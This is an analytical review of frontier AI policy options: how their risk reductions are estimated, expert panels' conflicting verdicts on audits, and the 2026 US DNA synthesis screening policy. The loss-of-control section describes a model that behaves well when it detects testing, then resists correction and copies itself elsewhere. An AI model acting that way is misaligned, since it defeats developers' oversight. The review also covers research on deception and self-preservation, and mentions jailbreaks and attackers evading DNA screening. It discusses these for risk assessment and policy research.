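# Policy options for frontier AI risk and the evidence behind their assessments

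## What frontier AI policy is meant to prevent, and how its effects are estimated

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model learns patterns from large amounts of data and can then do many kinds of work, from writing software to answering questions about virology. Governments, companies and researchers have proposed many ways to reduce the risks, and some of the proposals are now law. Most of the rules are too recent for anyone to measure their results, so analysts estimate the effects from other evidence. Their estimates can differ by a factor of ten or more.

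### Risk pathways and policy options

Most of these policies address two kinds of harm. Misuse happens when people deliberately use an AI system to do damage, for example in a biological attack or a cyberattack. Loss of control happens when an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot correct it in time.

Someone who wants to start an epidemic must find a suitable virus, make it in a laboratory and carry out the attack before anyone intervenes. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) describes how a future model might make each step easier by identifying dangerous viruses, coaching a novice through laboratory work, and helping to plan the attack, including how to evade DNA suppliers' checks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several developers added safeguards to new models in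 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

Cyberattacks often involve finding flaws in software and writing code that exploits them. Defenders use the same skills to find and fix flaws before attackers can use them. Bengio and colleagues reported that criminal and state-linked groups were already using AI models in their operations, but left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

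People fear losing control of a model that has learned goals its developers did not intend. Such a model might behave well whenever it recognises a test, then resist correction once people watch it less closely, for instance by copying itself to computers its developers do not control. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems lacked the capabilities to do this but were improving in relevant areas, such as working without supervision.

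Policies can act at many points along these pathways. Export controls on AI chips limit who can obtain the hardware to train and run frontier models. Pacing deliberately limits the speed of some frontier development, especially AI research done by AI systems. Disclosure laws require developers to report serious incidents and publish how they manage risks. In testing, governments or independent evaluators look for dangerous capabilities or behaviour, usually before a model's release. Some proposals would go further and let a government block a model. Access limits reserve the most dangerous capabilities for users the developer has vetted. Liability makes developers pay for harm that their models contribute to, which gives them a financial reason to prevent it. Downstream protection strengthens defences outside the model, for example by having DNA suppliers screen their orders.

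### How an assessment is built

An assessment starts from the baseline, the level of risk that analysts expect without the policy. The baseline accounts for other companies' models, existing tools, and safeguards that developers would have adopted voluntarily. The analyst then identifies the pathway to harm that the policy targets and estimates how much of the harm would occur through it. The next estimates are compliance, meaning how many of the relevant companies or people would follow the rule, and effectiveness, meaning how much of the risk the rule removes where they do. The analyst also considers side effects, which can be beneficial or harmful. For example, a safeguard that blocks dangerous biology questions may also block a vaccine researcher's questions. Finally, the analyst estimates the costs to companies, government, and people who lose useful services.

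The main steps fit into one formula:

yearly reduction in risk = p × s × a × e

Here p is the baseline probability of the harm in a year, s the share of that probability that passes through the pathway, a the compliance rate and e the effectiveness. As an invented example, suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, half of that chance runs through the pathway, 80% of developers comply, and compliance halves that part of the risk. The policy then lowers the yearly probability by 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points. If the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the policy prevents $2 billion of expected loss a year. That is its break-even point, so the policy is worth having if it costs less than $2 billion a year.

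If p is ten times smaller, at 0.1% a year, and everything else stays the same, the break-even point falls to $200 million. A policy that costs $1 billion a year returns twice its cost if p is 1%, but only a fifth of its cost if p is 0.1%. Break-even analysis can also start from a policy's cost and calculate the risk reduction that would justify it. To justify $1 billion a year when the potential loss is $1 trillion, a policy must cut the yearly probability by 0.1 percentage points, which is a tenth of the risk if p is 1% and all of it if p is 0.1%.

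Real estimates of p are at least this uncertain. Righetti, of the research organisation GovAI, estimated the yearly chance that an individual or very small group starts an epidemic with an engineered virus. His model has six parameters: the number of people with a given level of training, the share who could make a virus, the share who would be caught or stopped, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, and the resulting deaths. His baseline estimate was 0.15% a year, with a 90% interval of 0.02% to 1.4%. If AI enabled a further 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and produced satisfactory attack plans, his estimate rose to about 1% a year, with an interval of 0.15% to 13%.

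Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) gave their own estimates, with medians of 0.1% and 0.6% respectively. Because they were reviewing his analysis at the time, their agreement is weaker support than eleven independent estimates would have been. With his baseline interval, the break-even point for the hypothetical policy above ranges from $40 million to $2.8 billion a year.

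The formula also relies on unstated assumptions. Counting compliant companies gives the right value of a only if risk is spread evenly among them. If four of five developers comply but the fifth accounts for half of the danger, the effective compliance rate is 50%, even though 80% of developers comply. Attackers also adapt, and someone refused by one model may turn to another, so an estimate of e that counts every blocked request as a prevented attack will be too high. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adds that most risk management standards for AI date from before general-purpose models, so analysts have few settled methods to borrow.

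### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Incidents are the most direct evidence. They prove that a harm can happen and show how, but they are much poorer evidence of how often rare disasters occur. If a catastrophe has a 1% chance each year, there is about a 90% chance that ten years will pass without one. If the yearly chance is 0.1%, the chance of ten years without one is 99%. A decade without a catastrophe is therefore almost no help in distinguishing between two values of p that led to opposite verdicts on the invented $1 billion policy. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before the disaster of 1986.

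Controlled trials come closer to measuring cause and effect. In an uplift trial, researchers give some participants an AI model and others only existing tools, then compare how well they do a task related to a biological attack. The difference gives some indication of how much the AI model improves ability, but not of how many people would attempt an attack. In Righetti's model, that is a separate parameter, with a value below one in a million a year in every group. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports experts' view that uplift is hard to measure because laboratory work relies on unwritten skills and biological data are variable.

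Capability tests are cheaper and faster than trials with people, and developers can repeat them on every new model. They show what a model can do under test conditions. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examined how far such results support the case for concern about loss of control, using 19 studies of eight properties, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. Three of its authors scored each study on whether it measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered that property fully, and whether its results would carry over to real use.

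Uuk and colleagues rated loss of control "weakly plausible". This rating describes the strength and direction of the evidence and is not a probability, so it can't be used as p in the formula. No study scored highly on whether its findings would carry over to real use. Uuk and colleagues think this may never change for the most dangerous behaviours, because researchers cannot responsibly recreate the conditions in which those behaviours would matter. Their review covers only models available up to mid-2025.

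Expert forecasts can supply estimates where no record exists, but they have missed badly in this field. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), one of its forecasting studies found that language models had already crossed biological capability thresholds that experts did not expect them to cross until after 2030. Experts also disagree even when they reason in the same way. Righetti cites Matthew Bunn and John Mueller, who used similar models of nuclear terrorism and came to vastly different conclusions.

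Economic models, including models of slowing AI development, make assumptions explicit and show which ones most affect the result, but they cannot determine how large a catastrophe would be. In a model by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, the best mix of taxes and regulation for a transformative technology depends on thresholds of damage. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) discuss this model in *Dark Speculation* and ask how anyone would estimate that damage before it occurred.

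Historical analogies, such as those to tobacco or nuclear power, are useful for showing how institutions behave under pressure. They are of little use for estimating probabilities, partly because writers tend to pick cases whose outcomes match what they expect from AI.

### Marginal risk and option value

Much of the disagreement about a given model concerns its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what existing tools, information and other models already allow. If a search engine gives the same instructions for a dangerous procedure, a model that repeats them adds little risk. Marginal risk is a sound concept and usually easier to measure than total risk, but the estimate depends heavily on the baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several possible baselines: human performance on the task, the state of the world at an earlier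 date, the company's own previous model, or a competitor's model.

Letting safeguards depend on competitors' models is contentious. A safety framework is a developer's document on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published frameworks in October 2025 referred to competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly. Anthropic and OpenAI reasoned that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if an equally capable model without them is already available. Williams and colleagues reply that a company can seldom verify a rival's capabilities or safeguards. They add that some risks grow with the number of users, and that two models together may do more harm than either alone.

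Small increases in risk also compound. If each new model raises the risk by 5% over the last one, ten releases raise it by 63%, even though no single increase looks alarming. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) raises the same worry about standards weakening collectively. A government may need a different comparison than a company does. One developer's safeguards might barely change the total risk, while a rule that binds every developer could change it a lot, so a low marginal risk for each model is poor evidence against a common rule.

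Timing also matters because of option value, the value of keeping a choice open until decision-makers know more. If the invented policy costs $1 billion a year, it produces a net gain of $1 billion a year if p is 1% and a net loss of $800 million a year if p is 0.1%. A government that considers the two values equally likely expects a net gain of $100 million a year from adopting it. A government that could learn the true value before committing would adopt the policy only if p were 1%, so it would expect a net gain of $500 million a year. Learning first is therefore worth $400 million a year.

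This favours waiting only if the same choice will still be available later. Developers cannot recall an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, so a government that waits until after the release can no longer restrict that model. Laws can also be hard to undo, because companies and agencies organise themselves around them. One way to act early and still be able to reconsider is to pass a rule that expires after a few years unless legislators renew it.

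### The evidence dilemma and the dispute over evidence-based policy

Bengio and colleagues call the general problem the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change within months, while evidence about their effects takes longer to gather and major laws usually take years to pass. Governments that act early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, the harm may have become hard to prevent. The dilemma also arises because developers keep much of what they know about their models private, and competing developers have an incentive to release models quickly rather than test them longer. Their report, which over 100 experts wrote or advised on, recommends no particular policy.

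In September 2024, during the debate over the California safety bill SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that month, seventeen academics published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They argued that "highly committal" policy should require a high standard of evidence about the risks, and that legislating without a clear understanding of those risks might do more harm than good. They asked for research on marginal risk, more transparency, monitoring of harms after release, and a blueprint agreed beforehand for how policy should respond to possible findings, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm.

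Casper and colleagues replied in February 2025 that a demand for strong evidence can prevent the evidence from appearing. They argued that companies choose what to disclose and that researchers study what is easy to measure. Industry also funds or employs much of the field. They quoted a 2024 letter against the California bill alongside a doctor's 1965 testimony on tobacco and a 1990 paper against climate action, and invited readers to guess which was which. They also noted that five of the letter's seventeen signatories had undisclosed ties to for-profit companies, including Meta and several AI start-ups.

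The conflicts of interest are a reason to read the statement carefully, but they do not refute it. The historical parallel with tobacco and fossil fuels is also limited, because the warnings proved right in both cases. A fair test would include technologies whose feared harms never arrived.

The stronger part of the reply distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it, for example by making them register large models, assess risks or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they think it is a reason to adopt process regulation quickly, since these rules produce the missing evidence. They listed fifteen such measures and found that by February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine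 and the United States had fully adopted one, a government AI safety institute.

The formula in the previous part undervalues rules of this kind. A duty to register models may stop no attacks, so its e is close to zero, yet finding out whether p was 1% or 0.1% was worth $400 million a year in the example. The benefit depends on whether the disclosures bear on p and whether officials can use them. Casper and colleagues also argue that the burden is light because the large developers had already promised many of the practices. But a law that requires what companies already do changes little unless it stops them from quietly dropping the practice later.

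The two groups disagree less about process rules than their tone suggests, since Bommasani and colleagues also suggested a registry of capable models and reports of adverse events. They disagree more about how soon a government may impose a burdensome restriction and what would justify it. If Uuk and colleagues are right that some evidence on loss of control cannot be obtained responsibly, a single high standard of evidence for all risks would prevent governments from acting on loss of control until after the harm. But with a lower standard for dangers that are hard to study, governments could use almost any frightening story to justify a burdensome rule. The proposed blueprint could help where tests can produce findings in time, but it helps least with loss of control.

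The evidence officials see depends on who sends it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments to US federal agencies, found that universities, government bodies and civil society groups supplied more research and legal citations than other commenters did.

### Deciding without agreed probabilities

Cost-benefit analysis multiplies probabilities by losses and compares the result with the cost. It works well for a new drug, where doctors know what liver damage looks like and can count the cases. Carpenter and colleagues explain that it is harder for frontier AI because analysts cannot list all the possible events. This goes beyond what the economist Frank Knight called "uncertainty", where people can list the possible events but cannot attach probabilities to them. Analysts also tend to take the worst event on record as the worst that can happen. Carpenter and colleagues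 propose that one group write detailed disaster scenarios and that insurance underwriters, working separately, estimate the probability and cost of each. US terrorism insurers already make similar estimates. In one official exercise, they were asked to estimate their losses from a radioactive car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta.

*Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes robust decision making, which starts with candidate policies and tests each against many plausible futures to find the conditions in which it fails. Analysts then revise the policies, often by adding steps that take effect only if certain signs appear. Lempert's example is a mix of carbon taxes and technology subsidies. An ordinary analysis instead starts with the best available prediction and picks the policy that does best if that prediction is right.

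The table illustrates the difference by giving the net benefit of the invented policy and of a staged version, in billions of dollars a year, for three values of p. In the staged version, the government spends $50 million a year on monitoring and brings in the full rule only if p turns out to be above 0.5%.

| Policy | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Permanent rule | −0.80 | +1.00 | +9.00 |
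| Staged rule | −0.05 | +0.95 | +8.95 |

The staged rule is within $50 million of the best choice in all three columns, so people who disagree about p could all accept it. An analyst who was certain of p would never pick it, because it is not the best choice in any column. The next step is to look for futures in which the staged rule fails. If p is 5% and the monitoring misses the danger, the full rule never takes effect and the $9 billion advantage disappears. The advantage also disappears if the signs appear only after a developer has released the model's parameters.

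This method still relies on judgments about probability, because someone has to decide which futures are plausible enough to include. An analyst who adds a column for p = 50% can make nearly any restriction look prudent. The method also cannot test a policy against a kind of disaster that nobody has thought of.

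## Expert panels that rank the policy options

The effectiveness term in an assessment usually comes from someone's judgment. Researchers have tried to improve on a single analyst's guess by putting the same questions to a panel of experts. Some run a Delphi study, in which the experts answer over several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The panels have reached conflicting results, most visibly on whether outside auditors should examine AI models.

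### Opposite verdicts on audits

Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, describe a Delphi study they ran at RAND, a nonprofit research institute. In January and February 2025, they asked 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy three rounds of questions about 11 categories of legal and policy measures, to find out which would give people an incentive to make a catastrophe less likely, whether from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or loss of control.

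The experts considered most of the policy categories uncertain in both desirability and feasibility, and by the last round they had become more sceptical about the feasibility of most of them. They rated incentives to find and disclose risks and voluntary safety standards highest, and mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors lowest. They also thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years.

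Incentives to disclose make it safer or more profitable to report a flaw than to ignore it. A company can run a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who find problems, and a legislature can create a safe harbour, which protects researchers from legal action when they test a model in good faith. Neither measure obliges a company to fix the problems that outsiders find. Romanosky and colleagues suggest safe harbours and better-structured disclosure programmes as near-term improvements, and advise decision-makers to focus on measures that do not need the federal government.

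Experts in an earlier survey took nearly the opposite view of audits. In 2024, Risto Uuk, who later led the review of loss-of-control evidence described above, and his co-authors asked 76 experts to rate ways to reduce risks from general-purpose AI. The three highest-rated were incident reporting, third-party audits before release and risk assessments before release. Bug bounty programmes, which are similar to the RAND panel's favourite option, were on the list but not in the top three.

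Support for audits was even stronger in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), a spring 2023 survey of 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society. Of these experts, 98% agreed that companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks) should commission third-party audits of their models.

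### Why the panels disagreed

The RAND panel judged mandatory audits, whereas Schuett and colleagues asked what companies should do, not whether a law should require it. Someone can want every developer to hire an auditor and still oppose an audit law, perhaps because there are too few qualified auditors or because officials might lock in a poor method. Respondents from AI companies agreed with the survey's 50 practices more strongly than academics did, averaging 1.54 against 1.16 on a scale from −2 to 2. This does not show that the companies would welcome laws requiring those practices.

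The panels also used different criteria. Uuk's experts considered whether a measure would work and whether it was technically feasible. The RAND panel considered whether it was desirable and feasible as law or policy in the United States. These criteria can produce opposite rankings even among people who agree on all the facts. Suppose mandatory audits would cut the yearly risk of a catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points but have a 10% chance of becoming law, while voluntary standards would cut it by 0.03 points and have a 90% chance of adoption. Audits rank first by effect, but voluntary standards rank first when effect is multiplied by the chance of adoption, at 0.027 points compared with 0.020 for audits. If the chance of an audit law rises to 20%, audits rank first on both measures, because their expected effect rises to 0.040 points.

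Which ranking is more useful depends on the reader. A campaign group with a small staff should care about the chance of adoption, because effort spent on a hopeless bill is wasted. A legislator is in a different position because her own vote helps determine whether a bill is feasible. If enough legislators drop an option because experts call it infeasible, the prediction will come true because legislators acted on it.

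Politics probably does not explain the whole disagreement. The summary by Romanosky and colleagues, the better authority on the RAND study, reports that most categories were of uncertain desirability as well as uncertain feasibility. ThinkTankWeekly's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026), a short digest of the study, instead reports that the panel rated nearly all the categories as desirable and doubted only their feasibility. If the digest were correct, the two panels might hardly disagree about audits.

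The RAND panel consisted of US-based experts who work on AI technology and policy. Uuk's panel was three times as large and included specialists in particular dangers, such as chemical and biological weapons, critical infrastructure and discrimination. These specialists may give more weight to finding a danger before release than experts on US policy, who may think first of the lobbying against an audit law. It is unclear how much this difference mattered, because neither panel was asked the other's questions.

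Timing also mattered. In 2024 the European Union had already passed its AI Act and needed guidance for developers by May 2025, so a survey of technical measures could be based on the assumption that some binding rules were coming. The RAND panel met in the weeks around Donald Trump's return to office on 20 January 2025, when he revoked Joe Biden's main executive order on AI. This may be why the panel's doubts about feasibility grew from round to round. The experts may also have made one another more pessimistic, a known risk when panelists see their colleagues' answers.

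The difference in questions is the most convincing of these explanations, because it alone can reverse a ranking, even with the same experts and date. It also makes the RAND results weak evidence that audits would fail to reduce risk, though better evidence of what a group of informed Americans thought their government would accept in early 2025.

### How much experts expect mitigation to help

A third panel considered the size of the benefit but did not compare individual policies. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study that the MIT AI Risk Initiative ran from September to November 2025. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries on 24 kinds of risk, from fraud to AI systems that pursue unintended goals.

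For each risk they knew well, the experts imagined two versions of the next five years. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices and add no further measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. MIT FutureTech, the research group that hosts the study's data, gives the wording of the question.

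The table gives the panel's average probability of a catastrophe by 2030 for the four risks whose probabilities fell most and for power centralisation, one of the five risks that stayed above 10%.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Fall, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 10 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 9 |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 10 |
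| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 8 |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 7 |

The experts expected mitigation to cut these risks by about two fifths to three fifths, compared with one fifth for the invented policy in the previous section. If a catastrophe would cause a $100 billion loss, lowering its probability by 10 percentage points over five years is worth $10 billion, or $2 billion a year, for a single risk. But with mitigation, the experts still gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, and they expected average severity to fall by only about half a point or less on the five-point scale.

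These numbers cannot justify any particular law, because Saeri and colleagues did not specify the mitigations. They kept the description short on purpose, fearing that a figure such as a share of GDP would anchor people's answers. They acknowledge that experts may therefore have pictured different packages. One expert might have had stronger cybersecurity in mind and another a licensing system for models. The description also calls the efforts cost-effective, which implies that they do some good, so it is unsurprising that the ratings fell for all 24 risks.

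The higher risks fell by more percentage points, perhaps because they are easier to reduce. Saeri and colleagues warn that the larger drops might equally reflect work already under way, or the fact that a risk of 21% has more room to fall than one of 8%.

It would also be a mistake to add the risks together, because the categories overlap and a single event could belong to several. For example, an AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If 24 independent risks each had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 71%, but that calculation doesn't work for overlapping categories. The study did not ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe.

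The panel also rated how responsible different groups were for dealing with each risk. It gave its highest ratings to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues conclude from these ratings and from the economics of competition that voluntary action by developers is not enough. A developer that slows down to make its model safer bears all the lost business, while most of the benefit goes to others. Peter Slattery, a member of the research team, told MIT Sloan that "laws, treaties, and other collective-action mechanisms may become necessary."

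This is a serious objection to voluntary standards, which the RAND panel liked, because such standards are weakest when competition gives companies the most reason to abandon them. A defender of the RAND ranking could answer that a law cannot change those incentives if Congress never passes it, and that a voluntary standard at least gives legislators a tested text to adopt later. The MIT study does not settle the argument, because its panel said who should take responsibility but did not vote on whether mandatory rules would work better than voluntary ones.

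### How far to trust the rankings

If 60% of a randomly chosen panel of 24 people favours a policy, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points in either direction. The gap between the best and worst of the 11 categories may well be larger than chance would produce, but small differences in the middle of the list mean little.

These panels were not random samples, either. Saeri and colleagues could track 826 of their invitations, and 163 of those people (20%) completed the survey. Others came through professional networks or volunteered through a public form. People who worry about AI risk are probably more willing to spend three rounds rating it. The experts also rated only the risks in their own fields, where they may be more alarmed than outsiders. Only 34 to 163 of the 272 experts rated each risk.

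Adding experts to a panel does not remove the errors they share. If the experts' errors have an average correlation of r, a panel of n people carries about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent people. If r were 0.3, for example, 24 experts would be equivalent to about 3.0 independent ones and 272 experts to about 3.3. Someone who has read the same papers and attended the same workshops as everyone else on the panel adds little. A Delphi study may improve individual answers by spreading good arguments, but it also makes the answers more alike. The published margin for dangerous capabilities, from 16.9% to 26.4%, accounts for chance in which experts took part but not for any error they had in common.

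The field is small, so some of these studies share authors. Elie Alhajjar co-wrote the RAND study and is one of many contributing authors on the MIT one. Noemi Dreksler co-wrote both the 2023 survey and Uuk's. This overlap is no sign of misconduct, but it makes agreement between the surveys weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected researchers would be.

Some surveys also fail to separate good options from bad ones. In the 2023 survey, an average of 85.2% of respondents agreed with each of the 50 practices, and only 4.5% of all ratings expressed disagreement. Respondents took a median of 11 minutes and did not have to weigh the practices against each other. Schuett and colleagues wanted to find practices with broad support, and the result is useful for that, but it is much less useful to a government that can enforce only five of them.

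The greatest weakness of these panels is the lack of outcomes to check their ratings against. An expert who wrongly rates audits as highly effective may never find out, because catastrophes are so rare. Saeri and colleagues note that their panel consisted of risk specialists with no tested record as forecasters, and that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme events than superforecasters do (though in Righetti's small review of epidemic risk, the superforecasters had the higher median). They describe their figures as expert belief rather than calibrated frequencies. This caveat is easily lost when the figures are repeated. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the public web page for the study, opens its list of findings by stating that 18 of the 24 risks "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe.

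Rating policy measures one at a time hides how they depend on each other. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules has this problem. The blueprint reads as a list of obligations, but they form a sequence, and the most important ones depend on steps it leaves out. Third-party audits, for example, require access to the model and a standard to judge it by. An expert who rates audits as infeasible may only mean that this access and standard do not exist yet.

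The same blueprint shows how quickly political judgments can become outdated. In February 2025 the RAND panel placed mandatory audits near the bottom, but by June 2026 one of the largest developers was including third-party audits in its own proposal for federal law. That proposal was still far from becoming law, however. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that House Democrats had signalled strong opposition to a federal frontier AI bill and that House Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical. The panel's doubts about Congress therefore still looked reasonable, and its expectation that progress would come from the states fits the disclosure laws that California and New York have since passed.

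### The case for asking experts anyway

An official who ignores these panels still has to decide about audits, and will probably rely on a few advisers whose reasons nobody writes down. A panel at least draws on more people and leaves a record that others can criticise. Answers in a Delphi study are anonymous, so a junior researcher can contradict a famous one without penalty. The study's repeated rounds also help show whether two people disagree or have read a definition differently.

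The pattern of disagreement among experts is sometimes more useful than their average rating. The MIT panel reached consensus in 81% of cases where its median rating was that a group was "extremely vulnerable" to a risk, but in only 14% of cases where the median was "moderately vulnerable". Saeri and colleagues also distinguish disputes about who is exposed to a risk, which better evidence could settle, from disputes about who should be responsible, which depend largely on values. A government that commissions research on exposure will still have to settle responsibility politically.

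Both panels favoured measures that disclose dangers, although one judged the options by American politics and the other by technical merit. The RAND experts preferred incentives to find and disclose risks, and Uuk's experts put incident reporting in their top three. They did not agree on whether the law should compel disclosure, but their shared preference is a better reason to take it seriously than either ranking alone. It also fits the argument of Casper and colleagues that governments should begin with rules that produce evidence.

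Future panels could avoid several of these problems. Saeri and colleagues propose a separate Delphi study on how effective and tractable particular mitigations are. Its organisers could describe each policy precisely and ask separately how likely it is to pass, how many developers would comply, and how much risk it would remove if they did. They could also ask for conditional forecasts, as researchers have done for epidemic risk, and include questions that can be answered soon. For example, experts could predict how many incident reports a state will receive in the first year of its law, or how often auditors will find a serious flaw that the developer had missed. Their accuracy would give officials some basis for deciding whose judgment to trust on effects that nobody can observe.

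## Gene synthesis screening and model safeguards against biological attacks

Forecasters have estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic with and without two measures. The first is safeguards that stop AI models from giving dangerous help. The second is gene synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA or RNA to order check each order and customer for signs of danger. The US government tightened its screening rules in November 2026. Researchers have also run a large laboratory trial of how much AI helps novices, and its result surprised most of the forecasters.

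### Where each measure acts

AI advice could help throughout an attack, but the attacker still has to obtain genetic material, turn it into a working virus by hand and release it. The virus then has to spread faster than health authorities can contain it. Some attackers would fail at each stage, and a model raises the risk most if it helps them with the stages where they would otherwise have failed.

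Model safeguards limit the help an attacker can get from an AI model. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and some also run classifiers, separate programs that scan conversations and block suspicious ones. In its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes several layers of defence, including access controls and protection against jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards). It cautions that how well a safeguard works can depend on how the developer releases the model. For example, anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, notes that these safeguards are mostly voluntary.

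Screening takes place when someone orders synthetic DNA. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* explains that a supplier can tell from an order both what the customer wants and who the customer is. The supplier can compare the sequence with those of dangerous viruses and toxins, verify the customer, and report a suspicious order to the police. These checks apply equally to all customers, however they gained their knowledge, whereas model safeguards do nothing about people who don't need AI.

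An attacker who needs both a model's help and synthetic genes from a supplier must get past the model's safeguards and the supplier's screening. If each measure independently stopped half of such attackers, a quarter would get past both. But the measures may fail together, because a model without safeguards could also help an attacker evade screening, one of the dangers Righetti described.

### The US policy of November 2026

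On 5 November 2026, the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, known as NSTM-6. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its main rules. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research, directly or through another recipient, must buy synthetic nucleic acids (DNA and RNA) and the machines that make them from certified "Adherent Suppliers". The rules will be phased in, taking full effect in October 2027.

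To qualify, a supplier must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, through a verified screener. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the screening standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences, and test screeners and suppliers by trying to get past their checks. Suppliers must also verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. According to the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the health department will publish the list of approved suppliers in coordination with the Department of Agriculture.

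The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. Screening only mail orders would miss DNA made this way. Under NSTM-6, the machine must block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified.

A laboratory that breaks the rules can immediately lose its federal funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The government can also pursue violators under the False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the government. These penalties give universities a strong reason to control purchasing, but they don't affect buyers who receive no federal funding.

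ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the federal health preparedness office, shows that the framework before NSTM-6 already made screening a condition of federal research funding. Some coverage therefore overstates the change when it describes NSTM-6 as the first binding version of a voluntary norm. Suppliers largely vouched for themselves under the earlier framework, which a May 2025 executive order directed agencies to revise or replace. The larger change in 2026 is that NIST will verify the checks.

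The 50-nucleotide rule sets the length at which an order becomes subject to screening. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the 2024 framework had suppliers examine sequences in stretches of 200 nucleotides, with changes due in October 2026. Because the 200 figure is the length of each stretch compared, not a minimum order length, the 50-nucleotide rule is not a fourfold tightening.

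### Private buyers and other gaps

NSTM-6 does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier with both federal and private customers may choose to screen everyone, but one that serves only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. NTI adds that a later administration can revise the policy and that NIST's duties depend on available funding.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarises interviews in *Science* in which biosecurity experts raised further problems. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomed the policy but worried that an attacker could spread short orders among several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the rules cover only new benchtop machines, leaving many existing ones in use, and that scientists can alter DNA without ordering it from scratch. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy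 back or exchange old machines but does not require it. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move to verification real progress but doubted that NIST would have the money to do so much work in so little time.

Screening also depends on recognising dangerous sequences. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* argues that screeners who compare orders with lists of known agents will probably miss AI-designed agents over time. It recommends tools that assess what a sequence does. Whether NSTM-6 avoids this problem depends on the list and algorithm that NIST maintains.

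The share of suppliers that screen can be a misleading measure of protection. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 targets of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation, which wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. If the 90% applies to the suppliers that screen, a buyer who chose a supplier at random would face an effective check about 72% of the time. A buyer who knew which suppliers did not screen could avoid the checks altogether. The two targets would therefore protect much less without another of Sentinel Bio's aims, which is to keep attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through.

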